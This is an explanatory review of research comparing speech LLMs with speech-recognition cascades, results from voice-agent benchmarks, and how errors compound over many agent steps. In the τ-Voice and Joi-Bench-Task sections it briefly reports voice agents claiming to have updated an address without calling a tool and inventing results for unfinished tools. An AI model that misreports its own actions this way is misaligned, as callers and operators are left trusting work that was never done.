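On sorting spoken news items into four topics, Ultravox and a cascade with the same language model had an agreement score of 0.93. If the topics are equally common, that means they gave the same answer about 95% of the time. Two cascades that shared a language model but used a large and a small version of Whisper had similar agreement scores, between 0.93 and 0.98 across the tasks that require only the words. On commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement with a cascade rose from 0.65 to 0.78 when both used the same language model, so a good part of the apparent effect of hearing the audio came from a difference between language models.

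When Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against about a third by chance. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcription was correct. For example, both systems filed "iTunes selling Band Aid song" under business instead of science and technology, and neither a better recognizer nor a direct connection to the audio would have helped. Other shared errors began with a misrecognized word. In a question whose answer was Toronto, both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and answered New York. A speech LLM can evidently misrecognize a word and carry the error into its answer much as a cascade does, but without leaving a transcript in which an engineer could spot it.

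Other speech LLMs were less like cascades. Qwen2-Audio's agreement with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the tasks where words suffice.

Billa then looked for a transcript inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of its input as a list of numbers called a hidden state. To write a word, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by an output matrix, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. A method called the logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states in other layers, or at positions that hold audio, and finds the top-scoring word. It needs no extra training, so the words can't come from a separate classifier.

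In Ultravox's early layers the lens produced almost nothing from the transcript. By the last layer, 34% of the words and word fragments it produced appeared in the true transcript, and some passages were recognizable. Where the speaker said "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens showed "the House of Commons in July". Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23%, with more broken text in several languages.

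Billa also gave Ultravox's readout to a second copy of Llama as if it were a transcript. On news topics, the copy's agreement with Ultravox was 0.94, because a few keywords are enough to identify a topic. On commonsense questions, agreement fell to 0.25, and the copy answered 33% correctly, compared with 67% for Ultravox. Ultravox must therefore contain information that the lens cannot recover. A booking agent would need that information, because it could hardly work from a readout that turns April 27th into July.

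A model's hidden states can contain words that the model doesn't use, so Billa tried removing them. The method, LEACE, finds the directions in the hidden states that a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen property, and deletes them while disturbing the rest as little as possible. When Billa deleted the directions that predicted an utterance's first word, accuracy fell to between 0.0% and 0.3% on all five tasks for both models. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only four points, from 82.9% to 78.9%.

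The result probably doesn't prove Billa's conclusion that these models depend on an internal transcription stage. Random guessing would score about 25% on the news task and 50% on the two-way sentiment task, so a score near zero means the models had stopped giving usable answers. Billa applied the deletion at every step, including while the model wrote its answer, and a language model also needs information about words to read its instructions and write. A gentler deletion, aimed at the sequence of characters in the speech, left Ultravox at 63.8% on sentiment and 44.9% on commonsense questions. The agreement on wrong answers is better evidence that Ultravox works like a cascade.

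Pitch and loudness, which help convey tone, remained partly recoverable from the hidden states through the last layer, so the models do receive them. But deleting them lowered Ultravox's accuracy at naming the emotion in lines from the sitcom *Friends* by only 3.1 points. The three open speech LLMs scored between 30.2% and 43.6% on that task, while a cascade working from bare transcripts scored 51.8%. The cascade used a different language model from the other three systems, so this comparison, unlike Billa's matched pairs, doesn't control for the language model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only closed model in the study, equalled the cascade on emotion and beat it on sarcasm, 68.1% to 60.0%. This may be a sign that tone can help, or Gemini may simply have a better language model. Billa blames training goals that do little to reward the use of tone, and suggests training models on pairs of recordings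 with the same words and different intonation.

### The disagreement about noise

A direct connection to the audio should help particularly with noisy recordings, because each one is consistent with many possible transcripts. The two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether it does.

| | Papi and colleagues | Billa |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate whole sentences | Choose a topic, sentiment or answer from a short list |
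| Speech | People reading sentences in seven languages | Synthetic English voices |
| Noise | Babble (many people talking) and ambient sounds | Babble at four levels, from 15 dB down to 0 dB |
| Measure | Share of the quality score lost | Percentage points of accuracy lost |
| More robust design | Speech LLMs, except one called Spire | Cascade |

At 0 dB, where the babble is as loud as the speech, Billa's cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points, while the speech LLMs lost 3.9 to 12.7 on sentiment and commonsense questions. On sentiment, Gemini led the cascade by 2.0 points in clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 at 0 dB. Papi and colleagues found that babble lowered every system's translation score by at least 38%. When they read the output, they saw that in noise, recognizers often produced text that nobody had said, and that the language models, which had no audio to check against, repeated this invented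 text or made it worse.

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and cascades that use Whisper appear in both studies. Both studies also took their noise from the same collection of recordings.

The tasks differ much more, and in *PARSA-Bench* transcription errors harmed translation but barely affected multiple-choice answers. In Billa's own results, the fragmentary text from the logit lens was enough to reproduce Ultravox's choice of topic, which shows that choosing from a short list can tolerate poor text. The same babble noise could therefore ruin a cascade's translations and barely affect its topic labels. This explains why Billa's cascade lost so little, but not why the speech LLMs lost more on the same items. Synthetic voices may be part of the reason. The language models may be too, because Billa's noise test compared the speech LLMs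 with a single Qwen2.5 cascade instead of their matched cascades.

Papi and colleagues' measure divides the loss by the score in clean conditions, so a system with a low clean score can look robust. On the same kind of measure, OWSM, a direct model, had a gap of just 1.8% between standard Mandarin and regional dialects, the smallest of any system, although it scored only about half as much as the good cascades on clean read speech. Some of the weaker speech LLMs may seem resistant to noise partly for this reason. Voxtral probably doesn't, because its clean scores were as high as the cascades'.

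Neither result supports a general rule that one design copes better with noise. A booking agent does both kinds of task. Choosing between the cancellation tool and the booking tool is like assigning Billa's topic labels, and a cascade may well do it reliably over a noisy line. Filling in the room number is more like translation, where Papi and colleagues' results favour speech LLMs, but only in that noise degraded their translations less. A fair test would play the same noisy calls to a speech LLM and its matched cascade, then score the choice of tool and the room number separately. It would also need newer models, because Papi and colleagues left out anything above 32 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is well behind the closed models that companies were using by late 2026.

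## How much do agents lose when requests arrive as speech or in translation?

A misheard word matters only if it changes what the agent does, and translation scores don't measure that. Customer service calls are a better test because a program can check the company's database after the call. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from 278 tasks that researchers already used for text agents, so each task exists in typed and spoken form, with the same tools and company rules.

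### The same tasks, typed and spoken

Retail and telecom account for 114 tasks each, and airlines for the other 50. A caller might want to return one item, exchange another and correct an address, and might change their mind halfway. A language model writes the caller's lines and a speech synthesizer reads them aloud. The agent passes a task if the database ends in the state the task specifies and the agent has given the caller any information the task requires. There is no partial credit, and each agent gets one attempt at each task.

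Ray and colleagues tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI, all released between December 2025 and February 2026. All three take audio directly and can listen while they speak. In the clean calls, callers had American accents and waited their turn, and the only distortion was ordinary telephone compression. The realistic calls added other accents, background noise, gaps in the audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to somebody else in the room. For each agent, the table shows the percentage of tasks completed in the clean calls, then in the realistic ones.

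| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google, voice | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81 | 76 | 45 / 30 | 71 / 45 | 48 / 39 |
| Airline | 83 | 53 | 28 / 30 | 48 / 40 | 46 / 36 |
| Telecom | 90 | 34 | 20 / 18 | 28 / 21 | 58 / 40 |
| Average | 85 | 54 | 31 / 26 | 49 / 35 | 51 / 38 |

GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% on clean calls and 26% to 38% on realistic ones, where even the best succeeded less than half as often as GPT-5 did in text.

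To find out which difficulty did the damage, Ray and colleagues added them to the clean retail calls one at a time.

| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With everything | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

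Accents lowered success rates the most on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of one percentage point for Google's agent to 18 for xAI's. Some of the smaller differences could be chance. With 114 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so xAI's apparent gain from interruptions is probably chance.

The three difficulties don't seem to have made each other worse. OpenAI's agent kept 94% of its clean success rate with noise, 85% with accents and 80% with turn-taking. If the three acted independently, multiplying the clean rate by those shares would predict success on about 45% of calls that had all three, and the agent completed 45%. The same arithmetic predicts 29% for Google's agent, which completed 30%, and 31% for xAI's, which completed 39%.

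### When the agent mishears an email address

Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed calls. Of these, 43 came from tasks that two text models had completed but most of the voice agents failed even on clean calls. The other 48 came from tasks that most of the voice agents passed on clean calls but failed on realistic ones. Two people labelled the first critical error in each call, and they agreed on 84% before discussing the rest. The simulated caller caused this error in 14 calls.

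| First critical error by the agent | Failed even on clean calls | Failed only on realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, such as breaking a company rule | 13 | 16 |
| Transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 6 |
| No response, or out of time | 5 | 5 |

Calls most often broke down at authentication, where the agent has to establish who is calling. If the agent mishears one letter of the caller's name or email address, its search finds no matching customer. It then can't open the caller's orders, so it can't check the return rules, exchange the item or correct the address, and the whole task fails. All the agents had instructions to ask callers to spell such details letter by letter, but they often misheard the spelling too. On realistic calls, some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts.

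Spelling something aloud is of limited help because the agent has to get every character right. If an agent hears each character correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would get a whole 18-character email address right only about 70% of the time ($0.98^{18} \approx 0.70$). Asking the caller to repeat the address is unlikely to help as much as an independent second attempt would, since a caller whose "B" sounds like "V" will probably say it the same way twice.

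A misspelled email address usually matches no customer, so the failed search reveals the error and the caller gets no service. But the hotel's "room two" exists, and the agent cancels a stranger's booking. τ-Voice scores both outcomes as zero, so its pass rates measure how often agents fail callers but not how often they do something harmful.

Some other errors would be harder for a caller to notice. In one call the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without using any tool. Agents also completed one part of a request and left the rest undone.

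The labels may understate how much damage mishearing causes. The abstract of *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, a QCon AI talk on the benchmark, describes small distortions that lead to wrong tool calls and faulty logic several turns later. A rater who looks for the first critical error could reasonably pass over a slight mishearing and blame the bad decision that followed it.

### How much of the gap comes from speech?

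Much of the drop from 85% to 51% is probably due to a difference in reasoning rather than to speech, because GPT-5 and xAI's voice agent are different models. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both worked from text, yet they were 31 points apart, nearly as much as the 34 points between GPT-5 and xAI's agent, the best voice agent on clean calls. xAI's agent also completed 58% of telecom tasks by voice, while GPT-4.1 completed only 34% in text.

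The labelled failures fit this explanation. Two text models completed the tasks that most voice agents failed even on clean calls. On those tasks, the voice agents made 13 logical errors and 10 transcription errors. It isn't clear from the labels whether the voice models were weaker reasoners to begin with or reasoned worse because they had about a second to reply.

The drop from clean to realistic calls is better evidence, because the model stays the same. It was 5 points for Google's agent and 12 to 14 for the others. But the drop reflects more than mishearing. On realistic calls, OpenAI's agent correctly ignored coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people only 6% of the time on average. An agent that stops to respond to these can lose its place in a task even if it transcribes every word correctly. The drop also excludes any losses that speech had already caused on clean calls.

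An experiment can avoid these problems by changing only what the agent perceives. Xu and Wang's phone experiment did this for screens, and a basic screen reader's mistakes alone cut the agent's success rate by about half. That drop is comparable to the one in τ-Voice and much easier to interpret.

The equivalent for speech would be to give one language model the caller's exact words and then a recognizer's transcript of them. Ray and colleagues tested only models that take audio directly, so their results can't show whether a cascade would mishear more email addresses or fewer. Sierra, where three of the benchmark's four authors work, lists a cascade comparison as still to be published in its own account of the benchmark, *𝜏-voice*. Another weakness is that the accents come from synthetic voices, and Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative rather than definitive. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*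 (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real people, including their hesitations, and has a cascade among its six systems, but its tasks differ from Ray and colleagues'.

### Newer agents

Voice agents have improved quickly since Ray and colleagues ran their tests. According to Sierra, the best score under realistic conditions rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of that gain, 29 points, came at once when xAI released Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, a model that reasons before it answers. The tasks and audio conditions had not changed, which is another sign that mishearing was not the earlier agents' only problem, though the new model may also have heard better.

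Scores for the same model vary with who runs the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs τ-Voice separately from Sierra. Its results appear in BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* and, for the two newest models, in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index* (Riley, 2026). The 84.7% in the table covers English tasks and comes from Sierra's leaderboard in late October 2026, as cited in *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

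| Voice agent | τ-Voice score from Sierra's researchers or leaderboard | τ-Voice score from Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 35% | 38.8% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67% | 52.1% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | | 71.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 | 84.7% | 74.5% |

A 10- or 15-point difference for one model is as large as the effect of realistic audio in the original experiment, so small leads on this benchmark don't mean much unless the same tester measured both agents.

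GPT-Live-1's 84.7% is almost exactly what GPT-5 scored in text, but speech may still lower scores. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that the model handles the conversation and can pass reasoning and tool calls to a separate text model, such as GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis tested it with Astra, which is much more capable than GPT-5. Measuring any remaining loss from speech would require giving Astra the same requests in typed form.

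This design also brings back a handoff, because a text model that cancels bookings on behalf of a voice model depends on the voice model having heard the right room number. OpenAI presents GPT-Live-1 as a way to avoid the fragile handoffs of a traditional cascade, and for interruptions and timing it probably is. But misheard details can still be passed on within a single product, as they can in speech LLMs that behave like cascades internally.

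Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice agents in a total of 3,825 conversations, using 144 scenarios in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and street navigation. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 did best, passing 49.0% of the time, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 43.3% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at 39.8%. All five agents are older than GPT-Live-1 and Grok Voice 3.0.

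The scoring explains part of the difference from τ-Voice. Grok's conversations ended in the right state 77.9% of the time, far more often than they passed. To pass, an agent may also have to take the specified actions, say or refuse the right things or, in navigation, guide a pedestrian by a reasonably short route. Navigation also has a timing problem that database tasks don't. The caller keeps walking, so "Turn left here" can be correct when the agent plans it but wrong by the time the caller hears it.

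Voice agents can make mistakes even when the audio is clean. *Joi-Bench-Task* tested five commercial voice agents on English requests spoken in one synthetic voice with no background noise. With a single request, the agents chose the right tool and argument values on the first try in 96.7% to 100% of cases. With five or six requests in one conversation, they got every call right in only 63.8% to 88.8% of cases.

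Multiplying the accuracy on each request explains some of this. Gemini 3.8 Live got 96.7% of single requests right. At that rate it would get five in a row right about 84% of the time, close to the 81.3% it achieved. GPT-Realtime-1.5 made no mistakes on 60 single requests but got everything right in only 63.8% of the longer conversations, which implies that its accuracy on each request fell to about 91%. Having several things to do at once seems to have made it worse at each of them.

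Agents also did worse when callers changed their requests during the conversation. On average, they reported every result they owed the caller in 80% of conversations without changes, but in only 59% of those where the caller added a request while the tools were still running. When they failed, they usually handled the new request and dropped an old one. Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live sometimes invented results after a change, including for tools that had not finished, and better speech recognition would not prevent this.

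### Other languages

All of these tests are in English. EVA-Bench, a benchmark from the business software company ServiceNow, has 213 workplace scenarios across three domains, with 121 tools (ServiceNow, *EVA-Bench Data 2.0*). In December 2026 the company announced that it had extended the benchmark to nine languages, with the same tasks and business rules in each (Bogavelli, *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The figures below come from Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the announcement.

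The test covered six voice agents in languages that included French, Spanish, Italian, German, Dutch, Japanese and Korean. All six agents did worse than they did in English, losing an average of 17 points in task accuracy and 11 points in conversation quality. Accuracy fell by 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese.

The agents also ranked differently in Japanese than in English. Cartesia Managed Agents completed 86% of scenarios in English and 32% in Japanese, while ElevenAgents fell from 79% to 26%. The version of Gemini 3.8 Live that reasons before answering did best of the three in Japanese, at 50%. A company that chose its agent by English scores could have picked one of the worst for its Japanese customers.

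Cartesia's agent succeeded in all nine languages on only 7% of scenarios, and no agent did so on more than 12%. In Japanese alone, Cartesia's agent succeeded on 32%. If the same scenarios were hard in every language, its figure for all nine could be close to 32%. If failures in different languages were independent, it would be at most about 10%, even if the agent did as well in the other languages as in English. The actual figure is much closer to the second case, so different requests seem to fail in different languages, although agents that give inconsistent results from one run to the next would produce the same pattern. Either way, knowing which requests an agent handles in English is little help in predicting which ones it will handle in Japanese.

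Errors on exact values, such as booking codes, are a plausible cause. *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, from Parloa, a company that sells voice agents, compares GPT-Live-1 with dedicated speech recognizers on spoken codes and numbers. GPT-Live-1 was competitive in English but 9 to 21 points behind in German. In smaller tests in Spanish, French and Japanese, it trailed the best recognizer by 11 to 18 points. These are a vendor's own tests, and Parloa calls the smaller ones directional checks. They also don't explain why German did so well in EVA-Bench. Still, an agent that is good at ordinary conversation but poor at recognizing booking codes would have the kind of trouble that τ-Voice found at authentication.

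### Do recognition and translation losses add up?

Unlike EVA-Bench, whose agents converse in the caller's language, *VākQA* has a translation stage, and it includes enough combinations to show how the losses from two stages combine. Its 2,001 spoken Telugu questions come from YouTube quiz videos. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answers them, and a judge, also Gemini, scores each answer from 1 to 5. The answers average 3.63 when the model is given the correct Telugu text.

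*VākQA* tests two recognizers and two translators, separately and in all four combinations. Comparing a chain with a translator it doesn't use can hide the effect of recognition errors. For example, the best full chain scored slightly higher than one translator did with correct text, but it used the other translator, which scored 3.05 with correct text. The next table compares each chain with its own parts and shows how many points each loses relative to 3.63.

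| Recognizer and translator | Recognition alone | Translation alone | Sum | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless, then Seamless | 0.23 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Seamless, then Indic MT | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| IndicWhisper, then Seamless | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| IndicWhisper, then Indic MT | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The losses from recognition and translation add up with the better recognizer, but with the weaker one the full chain loses less than their sum, probably because translation couldn't further harm some questions that recognition errors had already ruined. There is no sign that errors in the transcript made translation more harmful than it is with correct text.

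Translation causes the larger loss in every row. It accounts for 70% to 80% of the summed losses with the better recognizer, but only a little over half when the weaker recognizer is paired with the better translator. An engineer with the better recognizer would therefore gain more from improving translation, while one with the weaker recognizer and the better translator would gain about as much from improving either.

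Machine translation lowers scores much more than the switch to English does. When people translated the Telugu questions into English by hand, Gemini scored 3.52, only 0.11 below its score in Telugu. A few questions lose meaning even in a careful translation. For example, "our country's first satellite" clearly meant India's in Telugu, and Gemini answered Aryabhata, but it answered Sputnik when asked in English. The loss from machine translation was especially large on questions about culture, where the average fell from 3.76 to 2.42 with the Seamless translator.

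Gemini scored 3.28 when given the audio directly, between its scores of 3.40 and 3.09 with the two recognizers' transcripts. Here too, mishearing persisted without a transcript. Asked in speech for the state fruit of Telangana, Gemini named a festival, apparently because the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike. The chains that translated into English all did worse than the direct approach, so translation hurt a model that was already good at Telugu.

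Models that are poor at Telugu, by contrast, scored higher when the questions were translated into English. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, scored 2.01 with perfect Telugu text and 2.38 after machine translation. Even with recognition errors added, its best full chain scored 2.13. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.41 to between 1.76 and 1.96 in the full chains. Translation lost some of the question, but these models gained more from working in English, which they handle better.

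Speech recognition and translation errors affect quiz answers less than tool calls, because a model can often use general knowledge to guess what a garbled question was about. A smaller agent might therefore understand a caller's request better in English but still fail to complete it if recognition or translation has changed the room number.

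## How do errors combine over many steps?

A cascade may have only three stages, but an agent handling a customer's request can take dozens of steps. The product rule, the simplest way to estimate how often such a chain succeeds, multiplies the success rates of its parts. If a recognizer is right 90% of the time, a translator 92% and the agent's tool call 95%, the estimate is that all three are right about 79% of the time ($0.90 \times 0.92 \times 0.95 \approx 0.79$).

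For an agent that takes $n$ steps with the same success rate $p$ at each, the rule gives $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to work out how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to some level $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success rate per step | 20 steps all succeed | 50 steps all succeed | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
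|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 693 |

An agent that fails at 2% of steps has about a one-in-three chance of getting through 50 steps without a failure. Halving the failure rate doubles the number of steps it can complete with the same chance of success, so an improvement that barely shows on a single-step test can matter a great deal on a long task.

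The formula $p^n$ estimates an agent's chance of completing a task with $n$ steps, each of which succeeds with probability $p$. It assumes that steps fail independently, that the failure rate stays constant, and that nobody repairs a failure. Real agents violate all three assumptions, but not every violation lowers the chance of success.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

On a noisy phone line, a recognizer that mishears the room number is also more likely to mishear the date. Failures then bunch together in the same calls, which leaves more calls with no failure at all. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Lin and colleagues, in their survey of uncertainty in agents, give the correction as

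$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes and $\sigma_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}$ is the standard deviation of step $t$'s outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together 81% of the time if they are independent, and 85.5% of the time if their correlation is 0.5 ($0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3$). Whatever the dependence, the answer must lie between 80% and 90%.

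Dependence between steps can matter much more when the steps are less reliable. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each succeeds half the time, so an agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying its two reports gives 25%, but the whole task succeeds 50% of the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The reports are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. Calibration at every step therefore doesn't guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole task.

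Real agents are often miscalibrated at each step too, and multiplying their confidence across steps makes the error worse. An agent that reports 95% confidence at each step but is right 85% of the time will estimate an 81% chance of getting four independent steps right, when the true chance is 52%. Lin and colleagues found this effect in chains of four unrelated questions, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where they measured a positive correlation between errors, overconfidence at each step contributed about ten times as much to the gap as the correlation did.

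There is an exact version of the product rule, which holds however the steps depend on each other:

$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

$q_t$ is the chance that step $t$ succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. The ordinary success rate, $p_t$, also includes runs that had already gone wrong. In the first coin example, the second step always succeeds if the first did, so the exact rule gives $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. In the second example, it gives $0.5 \times 0 = 0$.

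Lin and colleagues compared predicted and actual rates of consecutive correct steps on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps each. ALFWorld includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps from any position, so the researchers counted a step as correct if it didn't make the remaining plan longer. Multiplying the ordinary success rates gave a 49.0% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the actual figure was 62.2%. For 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual figure was 27.4%.

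Part of this gap probably arises because some games are easier, so their runs are more likely to be clean throughout. The agent played each game about four times, so Lin and colleagues could compare runs of the same game. Within a game, the correlation between a clean record so far and success at the next step was only 0.035, compared with 0.079 across all games. With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the within-game correlation was 0.021, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under a stricter definition that required each step to make progress, the correlations were much larger, at 0.395 and 0.265.

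The result thus depends heavily on what counts as a successful step. The hotel's translator and agent both succeeded if they are judged only on the text they received. Lin and colleagues also consider a standard under which a step succeeds only if the task can still be completed afterwards. By that standard, every step after "dos" fails, and the step results always combine correctly into the result for the whole task. But an agent can't observe during the call whether its task is still achievable.

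### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful, because a mistake can put an agent in a situation it handles badly. Researchers first analyzed this problem in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert, for instance at steering a car in a racing game. The training examples come from situations the expert got into, but *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the program's own actions determine which situations it meets later. One bad turn can take the car somewhere the expert never went, where the program has had no practice and is more likely to make another mistake.

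Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, and the task has $T$ steps. Ross and Bagnell proved that the extra cost of using the program instead of the expert is at most $T^2\epsilon$, if a step costs at most 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case the program is lost from then on and gets all $T-t+1$ remaining steps wrong, including step $t$. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

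$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1} \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

If an agent has a 2% chance of error at each step, and every step after its first mistake is also wrong, it gets an average of 3.7 steps wrong in a 20-step task, compared with 0.4 if the mistakes were independent. Doubling the task to 40 steps more than triples the average to 12.8, compared with 0.8 for independent mistakes.

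This is a worst case, and errors compound much less if they can be corrected. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over. If the expert could correct the mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. The bound requires $\epsilon$ to be the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches. The paper's training method, DAgger, therefore lets the program act, asks the expert what to do in the resulting situations, and adds the answers to the training data. For the hotel's agent, $u$ is small if the booking system has an undo button and large if the hotel has already given room two to somebody else.

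Much of a language model's training consists of predicting how a text continues, and after a string of errors, another error can be a likely continuation. Sinha and colleagues call this weakness self-conditioning. To study it, they gave models a list of words, each paired with a number between -99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

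Nearly all the models that Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the conversation went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already wrong.

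To separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length alone did not explain their errors. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models coped better with length but were no less susceptible to their own mistakes.

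When set to reason before answering, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting older turns from the conversation also helped models that don't reason, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on the deleted turns. Telling models to check their previous total helped less. Some ran out of room for text, and others made new arithmetic errors while checking.

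Reasoning stops old errors from causing new ones, but it doesn't necessarily correct the old ones. A model that adds the right number to a wrong total still has a wrong total. An agent that has cancelled a stranger's booking for room two can perform every later step correctly without restoring that booking.

Self-conditioning also helps explain why the ordinary product rule predicted too low a success rate in ALFWorld. A run with no errors gives the model no errors to imitate, so self-conditioning can't reduce the chance of a flawless run. It makes runs that already contain errors worse, which lowers the average success rate of later steps and therefore the product of those averages. The evidence for self-conditioning outside arithmetic is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar happened in about 20% of the failures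 on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, but they note that correctness is subjective in such tasks.

### The 17.2-fold figure

A much larger estimate of error growth comes from research on teams of agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They found that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work independently, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator oversees them. The independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step combines their results. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) repeats these figures.

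Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. They could not have failed 17 times as often, because the single agents already failed more than half the time. On a Minecraft planning benchmark where the teams did especially badly, they failed 83% of the time, not quite double the 43% rate for single agents. On financial analysis, the teams failed less often than single agents.

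In the revised version of their paper, Kim and colleagues call 17.2 a "trace-level" factor, which they estimated by analyzing the tokens in the agents' execution traces. They use the same value for all independent teams on every benchmark. In an earlier version, with 180 configurations instead of 260, they defined the factor as the ratio of failure rates and reported that it significantly hurt performance on tasks with many tools. In the revised analysis that effect is no longer significant ($p = 0.33$), and neither is the factor's direct effect on performance ($p = 0.66$). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate is nominally significant ($p = 0.02$), but not after the paper's correction for testing many effects at once.

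Kim and colleagues found smaller differences when they measured factual errors. Independent teams had an error rate 4.6% higher than that of single agents, while the rate was 22.7% lower on average for teams whose agents checked each other's work or had a coordinator check it. These results support the claim that checking helps, but they don't show a 17-fold difference in anything a user would notice.

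Simple accumulation could not produce such a large factor either. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* models a team whose agents err independently, each with probability $p$, and whose combined result is wrong if any error survives. With $n$ agents, the chance of a wrong result is at most $np$. Kim and colleagues' main comparison used teams of at most four agents, so accumulation could multiply the error rate by no more than four. Their independent agents also worked in parallel, so their figure is a poor guide to a cascade, where each stage works on the output of the one before.

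### Must long chains fail?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the product rule to language models in slides for a 2023 debate, one of them headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one piece of text at a time, each based on what it has written so far. If every piece has a fixed, independent chance $e$ of going wrong and no error can be corrected, an answer of $n$ pieces has a $(1-e)^n$ chance of being right, which shrinks exponentially towards zero as $n$ grows.

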